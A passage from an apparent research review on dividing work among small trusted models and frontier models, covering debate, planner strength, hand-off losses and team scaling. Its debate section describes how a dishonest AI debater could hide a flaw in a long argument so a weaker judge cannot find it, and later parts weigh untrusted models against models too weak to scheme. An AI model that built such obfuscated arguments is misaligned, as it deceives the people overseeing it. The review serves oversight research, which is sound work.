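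Supplying earlier results does not help every small prover. *TheoremBench* (2026) found that doing so helped two models substantially and a third modestly, but did not help a fourth, which does not reason before answering. Splitting proofs into lemmas has since spread to much larger projects. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that formalises long stretches of the mathematical literature by alternating between two agents. One attempts a proof, and the other adds helper lemmas when the first reports that the proof is too hard. The Putnam problems are no longer much of a test for the best systems. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several had solved all 672 in the current collection by September 2026.

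### Arguments that look right at every step

Most work has no proof checker, so people or trusted models have to judge arguments written in ordinary language. Splitting an argument into steps should make it easier to judge, and often does when the argument is short. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* gives a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, in which the third step wrongly turns 2k + 2j into 2(k + j + 1). Three checkers examine overlapping groups of steps. The two groups that contain the third step fail and the other passes, which narrows down where the error is.

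*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) describes how this can fail in *debate*, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker human judge. One debater supports its answer with several smaller claims, the other attacks one of them, and the process repeats until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to settle. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the smaller claims must be wrong, and an honest opponent should be able to point to it.

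But the opponent may not know which claim to attack. A dishonest debater can build a flawed argument with so many steps that nobody can find the flaw in a reasonable time. Suppose there are 100 steps and each looks 99% likely to be right. The opponent may have good independent reasons to think the conclusion is false, but if only one step is flawed, an attack on a random step has a 1% chance of hitting it. The judge cannot side with a debater who merely insists that there is a flaw somewhere, because the same complaint would defeat every sound long argument.

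Trusted models would not hide a flaw on purpose, but they can produce such an argument by accident and then fail to see the flaw. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI models for research in economic theory, warns that a reviewer who cannot refute a claim has not shown that it is correct. A faulty lemma that both the proposer and the reviewer believe would pass unnoticed.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A *prover* splits a claim into smaller ones, and an *estimator* gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. It can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%, and if the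 steps were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be only 37%. To win, the prover has to identify a step where the estimate is wrong, which a dishonest prover cannot reliably do if it does not know where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, but only under certain assumptions. The judge has to be right about the simplest claims, and training has to produce debaters that play the game well. True claims also need *stable* arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of their steps change slightly. A long chain in which every step has to hold is not stable. If the probability of each of 100 independent steps falls from 99% to 98%, the chance that all of them hold drops from 37% to 13%.

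The guarantee also assumes that the two debaters have similar computing power, so it does not cover a small trusted model acting as estimator against a frontier model acting as prover.

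## Who finds the split, and how capable the planner must be

Someone has to decide how to split the task before voting and checking can begin. That takes insight into the task, whereas the workers only have to carry out the plan. In the strongest results for small workers, the insight came from outside the workers. The prompts for the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping contained the strategy, and a strong model chose the lemmas for one of the small theorem provers. Another small prover chose its own lemmas, but only after training on examples from frontier models.

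If a planner finds a sound split with probability *g*, and an unsound one always ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability at most *g*. Voting with a margin of three gets all 480 one-minute pieces right 99.9% of the time, but if the planner finds a sound split only 60% of the time, the whole task still fails about 40% of the time.

### Splits written by people

A person is the most obvious trusted planner. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought studied what people could achieve by dividing hard questions among workers who had little time and did not know the whole problem. It began with a thought experiment about a person who has 15 minutes at a computer. That person can look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but cannot answer a question from an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose the person can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes and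 can delegate in the same way. Ought wanted to know which questions would still be out of reach.

In an experiment called Relay Programming, people collaborated on short mathematical programming puzzles. Open-ended questions were harder, because nobody can list the pieces of such a question in advance and the person asking often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In June 2019, Ought gave a presentation on the difficulties of delegating these questions to experts. Its experiments then turned to splitting up the evaluation of an answer. In a technical report from January 2020, people evaluated structured arguments for claims about movie reviews, one step at a time. This is a narrower job, because someone has already split the argument into steps. By 2022, Ought was publishing tools for writing programs in which a person specifies the steps and language models carry them out.

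The research group EleutherAI tested hand-written splits on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, by having it evaluate nested arithmetic expressions such as (3 + 4 × 2) × 5. The prompt contained either ten worked examples that simplified an expression from the inside out, one operation at a time, or only problems and answers.

| Depth of nesting | Correct when answering directly | Correct when working in steps |
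|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Padding the direct prompts with blank tokens gave the model a similar amount of computation but did not help, so the gain came from the steps themselves. The gain shrank with depth partly because GPT-3 made more formatting errors, such as unbalanced brackets, which spoiled 46% of its answers at depth 3.

EleutherAI also tried word problems with five answer options, where guessing is right 20% of the time. GPT-3 scored 22% without examples and between 21% and 22% with worked solutions in the prompt. The data were noisy, but EleutherAI also suspected that the worked solutions left out the hardest part, turning the story into the right calculation. Unlike nested expressions, which all follow one rule, each word problem needs its own idea. Small models are now much better at both kinds of problem, but the same contrast appears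 in recent work on harder tasks.

Having people plan the splits is practical when the work repeats. Someone who works out how to split the checking of one invoice can use the same split for a million. In a research or software project, nearly every task needs a new split, so people would have to spend much of their time working out splits.

### Small models that choose the split

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at replacing the human planner with gpt-4.1-mini, the small model from their Towers of Hanoi run. The task was to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, which is hard for language models without a calculator. One worker proposes two simpler problems and a rule for combining their answers. For example, it might split a multiplication by 60,507 into multiplications by 60,000 and by 507, and propose adding the results. The system collects 2*k* − 1 proposals, and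 other workers vote on them until one has *k* votes. The system then splits each simpler problem in the same way, down to a fixed depth. Workers also vote on the answers to the smallest problems and on the combined results.

Accuracy rose with *k*. The system eventually solved all the five-digit problems and reached its target of 95% on the six-digit ones, doing better on both than a single call to the same model. Nobody told the model how to split these problems, but school textbooks teach methods for long multiplication, so it only had to recall a split and apply it, which is much easier than inventing one.

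Repeated halving also creates many chances for error. Reaching 480 pieces takes 479 splits, and if each is sound with probability 0.99, all of them are sound only 0.8% of the time. Voting can fix this if, as before, workers are more likely to choose a sound split than any particular unsound one. Two sound splits can look different, so a model has to judge the proposals. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no suitable split, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

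The evidence is discouraging for less familiar work. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) tested pairs of models on 200 real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects. A manager model that could not see the code read each one and sent workers to investigate. It then wrote a plan, a worker carried it out, and the manager reviewed the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strong model and GPT-5-mini the weak one.

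| Manager | Worker | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Strong | 60% |
| Strong | Weak | 62% |
| Strong, but only reviewing finished work | Weak | 53% |
| None | Weak | 51% |

The manager's planning contributed most of the improvement, since reviewing alone added only two percentage points. On 50 of the tasks, Liu also had the weak model manage a copy of itself. The pair solved 21 tasks and used about five times as many tokens as the weak model alone, which solved 22. A one-task difference is too small to be meaningful in this sample, but planning by the weak model brought no visible benefit. The weak manager's plans looked reasonable but named files that did not exist or missed the cause of the bug, and the worker spent its attempts following them.

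The strong manager's plans specified the code changes, ideally as exact text to find and replace, so they sometimes contained most of the solution and left the weak worker little to work out. The result therefore does not quite show that any model can do the remaining work once a strong manager has done the thinking.

### Whether the planner or the worker matters more

Several recent experiments vary the strength of either the planner or the workers while holding the other fixed. The largest is in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026). Teams of agents had to rebuild 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter, using only the documentation and a runnable copy whose code they could not read. A lead model split the work, and workers reported back to it. The models were from the GPT-5.6 family, in which Sol is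 the strongest, Terra is in the middle and Luna is the cheapest.

When all the workers were Luna, replacing a Luna lead with Terra raised the team's score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by a further 15.4%. A Terra lead with Luna workers still scored 10.3% less than Sol working alone. Samway and colleagues conclude that the lead limits how well a team can perform, while the workers determine how cheaply it reaches that level.

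They also found that cheap workers were most useful for planning, which here meant exploring how the original program behaved before anyone wrote code. The lead still decided how to divide the task and how to use the workers' reports. Sol with Luna workers in this role achieved 47.5% of the improvement that an all-Sol team achieved over Sol alone, for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code instead, the team did worse than Sol alone and cost more. In a smaller test with Sol teams, the lead gained most by delegating the coding, but the files and function outlines were already in place, so much of the work had already been divided.

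One result favours trusted models. Luna leading other Lunas did better than Luna alone, unlike Liu's weak pair. The tasks may explain the difference. Investigating a program from the outside is easy to divide because workers can try different options at the same time, and dividing it badly wastes effort but doesn't send anyone after the wrong bug. However, Luna is a recent model from a frontier developer, and nobody has shown that it is weak enough to be trusted.

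*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired planners and workers of different strengths from four model families on 84 everyday office tasks in banking, travel, messaging and calendar management. Here too, a weak planner lowered performance more than a weak worker did. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares models as leaders of large teams. GPT-5.4 came first on six of its eight tasks, while a model with 30 billion parameters was noticeably weaker at delegating work and combining the results.

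The main evidence on the other side comes from *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *LoopArena* kept one coding model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as the worker and varied the model that guided it through 80 long programming tasks, with three runs of each. After every round of work, the guide read a report and either gave the next assignment or stopped the run.

| Guide | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
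| None | 27.5% |
| A program that repeats the original goal | 31.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3% |

General capability poorly predicted how well a model worked as a guide. The small Qwen3.6 model, with 35 billion parameters, did exactly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, and the best guide completed only six more runs out of 240 than either. A program that only repeated the goal provided more than half of the small model's improvement, and two guides did worse than that program.

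Wang and colleagues' experiment is only limited evidence against the need for strong planners, because the worker was a capable coding model that kept its whole conversation from round to round and so could do much of the planning itself. The guide chose what to do next but did not have to split the task into pieces for workers who had never seen the rest. The experiment suggests that a small model can supervise a competent worker well enough, but it did not test whether a small model can plan isolated pieces.

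A stronger planner can do worse if its plans do not suit the workers. In *DCAS* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter worker solved 57.8% of tasks with plans by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 54.2% to 56.0% with plans by the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Opus may have left out steps that it didn't need spelled out but the worker did, although the surrounding software may also have suited Sonnet better. The gap was larger in *Memento* (2025), where OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the worker. The system scored 70.9% with GPT-4.1 as planner and 63.0% with o3 as planner. The o3 planner often answered the question itself without making a plan, or wrote long plans that misled the worker.

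A planner has to understand the task well enough to find a sound split, and it has to describe each piece at a level the workers can manage. Developers may be able to teach a small model to write such descriptions, through training or careful prompts. Finding a sound split takes more ability when the task is harder, which is why the experiments with hard, unfamiliar work mostly favour strong planners.

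### Strong planners and cheap labour

If a frontier model plans, small models can take over much of the remaining work. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) built a system around Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in which a frontier model stays in charge of every task but delegates errands to a small model on the user's own hardware. The small model searches the code, reads files, runs tests and reports back in at most 150 words. The frontier model is instructed to make the code changes itself and to check any reported fact before relying on it.

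The table shows the results on 50 long programming tasks, with GPT-6.1-Sol in charge.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Frontier cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model alone | 29 | $2.11 |
| With a helper of 27 billion parameters | 29 | $0.70 |
| With a helper of 2 billion parameters | 30 | $0.71 |

The larger helper reduced the frontier model's cost by 67%. The frontier model answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly both with and without the helper, but using the helper cut the cost to 41% of the original. Part of the saving on programming came from the instruction, which also made the frontier model work more economically. With the instruction but no small model, the cost fell to 60% of the original. Savings were smaller with Claude Opus 5.5 in charge, where the cost fell only to 69%, because it plans before it acts and has less routine work to hand over.

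Splitting the work cut costs without making the system less dependent on the strong model. Gu and Lin also ran the small models alone on 30 of the long programming tasks, and the larger one solved 5 and the smaller one none. The cost figures measure how much reading and testing moved to small models. The frontier model still made 47 calls per task, down from 176, and those calls included nearly all the decisions about what to change and how. A user who wanted to remove the untrusted model would have to find another way to make those decisions.

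The instruction mattered most for the weakest helper. Without it, the frontier model delegated more freely, and with the 2-billion-parameter helper it solved 22 tasks, seven fewer than alone. Delegating the coding can also increase spending on the frontier model. In a case study in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a strong model wrote specifications for a cheap worker model and then reviewed its code. In one arrangement, the strong model cost about 8.6 times as much per verified success as when it did the work directly, because specifying, reviewing and rescuing the work used more of its tokens than writing the code would have.

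Another option is to use the strong model once and then remove it. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) does this for deciding whether a conversation or an AI agent's log complies with a written policy. Strong models turn the policy into a program that sends narrow questions to weak models, extracts facts with ordinary code and combines the answers into a verdict. The program starts as a single question, the policy itself, and the strong models test it on labelled examples with a weak model answering. When a verdict is wrong, they trace the error to a badly worded question or faulty code and revise that part. Other strong models invent cases in which the program's verdict is likely to conflict with the policy, and these become new tests.

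If the weak model cannot answer a question reliably, the planner rewords it or splits it further, so weaker workers end up with programs that have more questions. This trial and error fits the split to the workers and avoids plans that assume too much of them. The finished program runs on weak models alone, with accuracy comparable to that of frontier reasoning models. A plan from an untrusted model must be checked, and a short, fixed program is easier to check than new instructions for every task. Searching for a program is worthwhile only if it will handle many similar cases, which is also true of a split written by a person.

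### Small models in charge of strong ones

Small models can learn to direct other models. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to choose among tools and other models, including stronger ones. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained to direct teams of frontier models more powerful than themselves, with results that rival those of the best single models.

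Such a leader can succeed without understanding much of the solution, because the workers supply the insight and the leader mainly needs to know which worker is good at what. These systems reach frontier-level results without a frontier-level leader, but they still need frontier-level workers.

An informal experiment restricted the strong model much more tightly. A weak model made most or all of the decisions, and the strong one supplied only hints, as next-token probabilities. The weak model could use a hint only if it understood the hint's purpose and could explain in plain language why the hint was correct. This did not work very well with the models then available, though it might improve as both models become more capable. The restriction also slows the work and lowers its quality. The most valuable hints are probably ones the weak model could not have thought of, and many of these will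 be hard for it to explain.

### When the split itself is wrong

If the split is wrong, even perfect workers produce a wrong result. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, give an example in which a planner adds 1160 and 2245 by cutting each number into blocks of two digits. One worker adds 11 and 22 and gets 33. Another adds 60 and 45 and gets 105. Both are right, but writing the results side by side gives 33105, while the true sum is 3405. The split ignores the 1 that has to carry from the right block to the left.

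Two blocks of two random digits add up to 100 or more 49.5% of the time, so this split fails on about half of all additions of four-digit numbers. Ten-digit numbers have four boundaries between blocks, and the chance that no carry crosses any of them is 0.505^4, or 6.5%. A planner that tried the method only on a few examples with no carry between blocks, such as 1133 + 2244, would have no reason to doubt it.

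Neither voting nor testing each piece helps, because the workers already agree on correct answers to their pieces and the mistake is in how the task was split. Someone has to check the combined answer or notice that the pieces affect each other. The fix here is to add the blocks from right to left and pass each carry to the next worker, which makes each worker wait for the one before.

Shin and colleagues used such splits to train small models on their own combined answers. In the addition test, a model that could add numbers of three to seven digits labelled longer sums block by block, trained on those answers, and repeated the process with still longer sums. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as wrong answers accumulated. When a filter removed every example in which a carry crossed from one block to the next, accuracy improved again, and the model even learned to handle such carries in test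 sums.

The filter worked because the researchers knew exactly when the split would fail. In a second task, the model had to find the longest run of identical symbols in a string. Cutting the string in two can also cut the longest run, so that neither half contains the answer. A filter removed these cases, but this still left the model poor at runs much longer than any it had seen within one piece.

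*Maestro Order* (2026) describes software for coordinating models. Its conservative rule is that the planner should split a task only if the pieces are independent or have a clear order, and if each piece can be verified. Otherwise, the planner should leave the task whole and check the final answer. When the right split isn't clear in advance, the planner solves one piece and uses the result to revise the rest of the plan. Block-by-block addition fails the first condition, but a planner can detect this only if it takes carries into account. When a planner correctly leaves a task whole, trusted models can do the task only if one of them can do all of it.

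## What is lost when pieces are handed over and joined

Even with a sound split and competent workers, the hand-offs of instructions and results can lose something that the whole task depends on.

### Two correct halves that do not fit

Suppose a small hotel wants a program that reads a booking form and works out the price at £100 a night. The planner asks one worker for a function that reads the form and returns the start and end of the stay. It asks another for a function that takes the start and end of a stay and returns the price.

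A guest books the nights of 3, 4 and 5 May. The first function returns 3 May and 5 May, the first and last nights, as its test requires. The second function treats the end of a stay as the day of departure. It passes its test, which supplies 3 May and 6 May and requires a result of £300. When the planner joins the two functions, the program charges this guest £200, and a guest who stays one night pays nothing.

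Both workers followed a reasonable reading of their instructions, and neither could see the other's choice. Voting on each half would not help if most workers read each instruction the same way. A note in the first worker's report would help only if the planner passed it on, and a planner summarising many reports might well drop such a small detail.

A single test of the joined program would expose the mistake. Course slides from UT Austin recommend settling the interface (the form in which the pieces exchange data) before agents start work in parallel, then running integration tests on the joined pieces. This works if the planner knows which details to settle. A large program has thousands of such details, and a planner that could settle them all in advance would already have done much of the design.

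### What isolating questions costs and gains

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues made an early measurement of what is lost when a model answers subquestions in isolation. They gave an Anthropic model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three ways of reasoning. The model reasoned in one passage, wrote and answered subquestions in one passage, or answered each subquestion in a separate context and then combined the answers. To decide whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, for example, it might ask separately how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is.

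| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after researchers altered the reasoning | Accuracy lost to a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Writing subquestions lowered accuracy very little, but answering them in isolation lowered it by about four percentage points. Isolation also made the written reasoning more *faithful*, meaning that it better reflected how the model reached its answer. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the model changed its answer more often, which suggests that it was using what it had written. Misleading cues, such as a user's wrong suggestion, also did less harm, because a worker answering a subquestion usually didn't see them. Isolation removes harmful context along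 with useful context, and people who check a model's work by reading its reasoning may accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for these benefits.

### Findings passing up a tree of agents

These questions needed only one round of joining. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models what happens when results pass through several levels. The model is a tree of agents with *N* findings, such as facts or test results, at the bottom. Each agent receives *b* items, writes one summary and passes it up, until the top-level agent writes the final answer. The *yield* is the average number of findings that survive into the final answer.

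In the model, each item survives a summary with probability

r(b) = C·b^(−δ)

Here *C* is the chance that an item survives when it is the only one, and δ measures how quickly crowding lowers that chance. A single agent that handles everything has a yield of *N* times *r(N)*, or C·N^(1−δ). With two tiers, each agent handles only √N items, but every finding has to survive two summaries:

N·(C·(√N)^(−δ))² = C²·N^(1−δ)

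Smaller batches reduce the crowding at each tier, but every finding goes through it twice, so the total effect of crowding stays the same. The second tier just adds another factor of *C*. It also requires instructions from one agent to another, and a worker follows them as intended with probability μ. For *L* tiers, the formula becomes

yield = C^L · μ^(L−1) · N^(1−δ)

Since *C* and μ cannot exceed 1, an extra tier can never raise the yield.

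He estimated all three constants from existing records. For δ, he used 600 production runs of a research agent, whose searches returned 98,768 web addresses. The agent was less likely to open an address if its context already held many others. Among addresses returned when the agent would go on to open 6 to 12 more, it opened 11.5% of those that joined 5 to 15 others in its context, but only 3.0% of those that joined more than 250. In two of the five groups with different numbers of openings left, the chance rose again in the fullest contexts, but the overall estimate was δ = 0.34.

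For *C*, the relevant cases were 550 searches that returned a single result. The agent's next message mentioned that result 57% of the time.

The estimate of μ comes from MAST, a catalogue of 14 ways teams of models fail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues built it from 150 expert-annotated runs, then released many more labelled runs. According to He, the data now cover 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks, and 75% show at least one failure. Specification problems appear in 58%, misalignment between agents in 53%, and verification failures in 55%. The catalogue describes how teams fail but does not show whether one agent would have done better on the same tasks.

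Hand-offs could be counted in 1,012 of these runs. Misalignment was more common in runs with more hand-offs, at a rate that implies μ = 0.939, so about one instruction in sixteen fails to produce the intended work. A second tier therefore keeps 0.571 × 0.939, or about 54%, of what one agent would. If a model wrote separate instructions for each of the 480 one-minute pieces, about 29 workers would not do the intended work.

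### Fewer errors at the top

Extra tiers have a compensating benefit. A worker's context disappears when it finishes, but the top-level context lasts for the whole task, so an error there can affect everything that follows. A single agent takes all *N* findings into that context, while the top agent in a tree takes in only N^(1/L) summaries. If each item is wrong with probability ε, the chance that no wrong item reaches the top is

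(1 − ε)^(N^(1/L))

The table applies the formulas to 100 findings, with 2% of items wrong.

| Tiers | Findings that reach the answer | Share of one agent's yield | Chance of no error at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 100% | 13% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 54% | 82% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 29% | 91% |

He multiplies the yield by the chance of no error, and by this measure two tiers are best here. The best number of tiers grows very slowly with the number of findings, to three for 10,000 and four for a million.

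This calculation assumes that a summary is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding. Under the same formulas, a worker with ten findings passes on about 2.6 of them. If errors pass through as easily as facts, the top agent receives about 26 findings, and the chance that all are correct is 59%. That is much higher than 13%, mainly because the top agent receives fewer findings, both right and wrong. The calculation also treats one wrong fact as fatal, which He acknowledges is too harsh.

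Splitting can also save money on large tasks, because an agent with a long context rereads it repeatedly, and each rereading costs money. For the same spending, two tiers deliver more than a single agent does once a task has more than about 400 findings. Most work is smaller than that. In the production sessions that He examined, the median number of tool results was 22 for Claude Code and 40 for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and only 7.8% of sessions started a second agent.

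### How far to trust the 54%

The 57% figure is based on whether an agent mentioned a search result in its next message, while the result was still in its context, rather than on a real hand-off. The agent could still use an unmentioned result later, and many results aren't worth mentioning. A worker writing a careful report for its manager might keep much more, or it might leave out something the manager had no other way of learning.

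The survival formula also fits small batches poorly. When a search returned between 5 and 41 results, the agent mentioned about a third of them, regardless of how many there were. If every agent kept a third of any batch, adding a second tier would reduce the yield to about 31% of one agent's. But if agents handling ten items keep 35%, as in the search data, and a single agent handling 100 keeps the 12% that the formula predicts, two tiers would deliver about as much as one agent. The loss from adding a tier therefore depends heavily on how much agents keep from a long context compared with a short one, and no single constant can describe it.

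The estimate of μ has weaknesses too. Nearly all the evidence that misalignment grows with the number of hand-offs comes from one framework. Runs that go wrong also tend to continue longer and contain more hand-offs, and the model counts a misdirected worker's output as worthless. These last two problems make tiers look more harmful than they are.

He assumes that findings survive or disappear independently, but real summaries often drop related facts together. At a given survival rate, this does not change the average yield, but it changes how often all the facts needed for an answer survive. If an answer needs three facts and each has a 57% chance of surviving, all three survive 19% of the time if the losses are independent, but 57% of the time if the facts always survive or disappear together.

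Some findings also matter more than others. A summary that drops nine useless search results and keeps the decisive one loses nothing of value. In the hotel program, losing one convention about dates would make the price wrong even if every other fact survived. If the planner can identify the crucial facts, it can send them by several routes. Three independent reports of the same fact would raise its chance of survival from 57% to 92%.

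### Which tasks gain from a team

The yield model treats all findings alike, so it cannot show which kinds of work to split. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The paper's first version covered 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and the current one covers 260. In one kind of team, agents worked separately and the system pasted their answers together. The other three used a coordinator, a debate among equals, or a coordinator plus direct messages between workers. All arrangements had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. The table shows average success rates.

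| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis gained most from a team of agents because the work divides naturally. One agent could read the news, another company filings, and a third assess the effect on operations. In the video game Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among different agents, although only the crafting was necessary, and spent much of its budget on messages.

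The fixed budget compares arrangements fairly, but it disadvantages teams of cheap models, whose main strength is that users can afford many more calls. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that these systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent work. If the worker models are very cheap, their lower price could offset the extra tokens.

An extra tier of coordination can also restore some context. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of errors, agents failed to use earlier information in 16% to 25% of baseline cases, but in only 8% with a coordinator. This suggests that a coordinator can notice what a worker has overlooked.

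The most reliable predictor of a team's benefit was how well one agent did alone. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents rarely helped. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes this as a practical rule rather than a universal principle. The rule correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of the combinations used to check it, though office work is a mild exception.

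Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, concentrated on speed. Their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November. They gave teams of one to five identical agents three programming projects, each with 20 subtasks, and varied how many subtasks depended on others. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits how much faster *n* workers can finish if a share *w* of the work can run in parallel:

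speed-up = 1 / ((1 − w) + w/n)

Five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% is. The teams generally followed this pattern: projects made of independent subtasks sped up most, and those with long chains of dependent subtasks sped up very little. On those chains, teams with assigned subtasks used 5.8 times as many tokens on average to finish only 1.13 times as fast.

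When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speed-up across all runs was 1.36. When the agents chose their own, it was 0.88, which is slower than one agent working alone. Self-organising agents edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's work and started subtasks before finishing the ones they depended on. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests during the run, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. However, a fast self-organising agent could take over work from a slow one. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), a follow-up by Mieczkowski and seven co-authors, proposes a compromise in which the team builds and updates a shared map of the subtasks.

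Other recent work also suggests that coordination is the main weakness. Diyi Yang, senior author of a study described in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that represented different users but shared a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. One agent serving everyone did better in all four simulated settings. Simple rules sometimes helped. For example, preventing agents from placing an order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task.

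Large teams can still produce impressive work. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel, for $20,000. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% of 23 very hard mathematics problems with independent agents, and 78% when the agents first explored different ideas and then checked promising answers as a team. That gain came from searching more widely and checking more carefully, not from cutting a proof into isolated pieces.

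### What changes with weak models

Most of these measurements come from strong models, and none of the studies tested whether its models were too weak to scheme. Mieczkowski and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, and the production sessions came from leading commercial coding tools. The partial exceptions are Radhakrishnan and colleagues, whose model shared its base with Claude 1.3 (weak by 2026 standards), and Kim and colleagues, who included GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

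The results from those smaller models are somewhat encouraging. A weak model is more likely to start below the 45% threshold, where a team can help. On web research, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. Also on web research, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, unlike in most experiments on planners. But a low starting point does not make a task divisible, and no kind of team did well at planning in Minecraft.

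The losses at each hand-off may well be larger for weak models. If a weak model kept a lone item 40% of the time and followed 85% of its instructions, a second tier would keep only 34% of one agent's yield. Weak models also handle long contexts less well, so they may need more tiers for the same task. Evidence on whether stronger models cooperate better is mixed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found no link between capability and cooperation among eight models, even though helping had no downside for them. But a forum post on Anthropic's experiments, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, describes Claude Mythos 5 as far better at coordination than earlier models.

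Developers can avoid some of these losses by using ordinary code for the hand-offs. In the million-step puzzle, a program wrote every prompt from a template and passed on the exact position of the disks, so no model had to summarise anything. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they work together as long-lived equals. A program can pass on whole files, reject reports that omit a required field and test the joined product. But it can do so only for information that someone knew to ask for. When a worker discovers something nobody anticipated, a weak model has to recognise that it matters to the other pieces.

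## How close teams of small models come to frontier models

Despite these losses, some systems built entirely from small models have matched a frontier model on the same task. The implications for trusted models depend on whether the frontier model had the same help and whether the small models are also weak.

### A small model that manages itself

*GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, August 2026) tested a *scaffold* (software that organises a model's calls) in which one model plays every role. As manager, it reads a programming problem and writes a short strategy with three to six tasks. The first worker lists the main difficulty, possible approaches and pitfalls, without writing any code. The manager then picks one task at a time, and a new worker carries it out and updates shared files that hold the plan, the notes and the current program. Every call starts with an empty context,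 so the team can pass information from one call to the next only through these files.

Ordinary code could also run each new program on the problem's sample tests for 73 of the 100 problems. If a program failed a test, the loop continued even if the manager had declared the problem solved, up to a limit of ten rounds. The name stands for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans", and some reports describe five copies of a small model, but the number of calls varies. Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, averaged about 6.5 calls per problem.

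The problems were the most recent hard ones in LiveCodeBench, a collection of tasks from programming contests. Each model attempted all 100 five times.

| Model | Parameters | One call | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | 90.4% | not run |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 66.8% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 84.2% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 88.4% | 92.0% |
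| GPT-5.6-Terra | undisclosed | 80.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | undisclosed | 70.4% | 81.2% |

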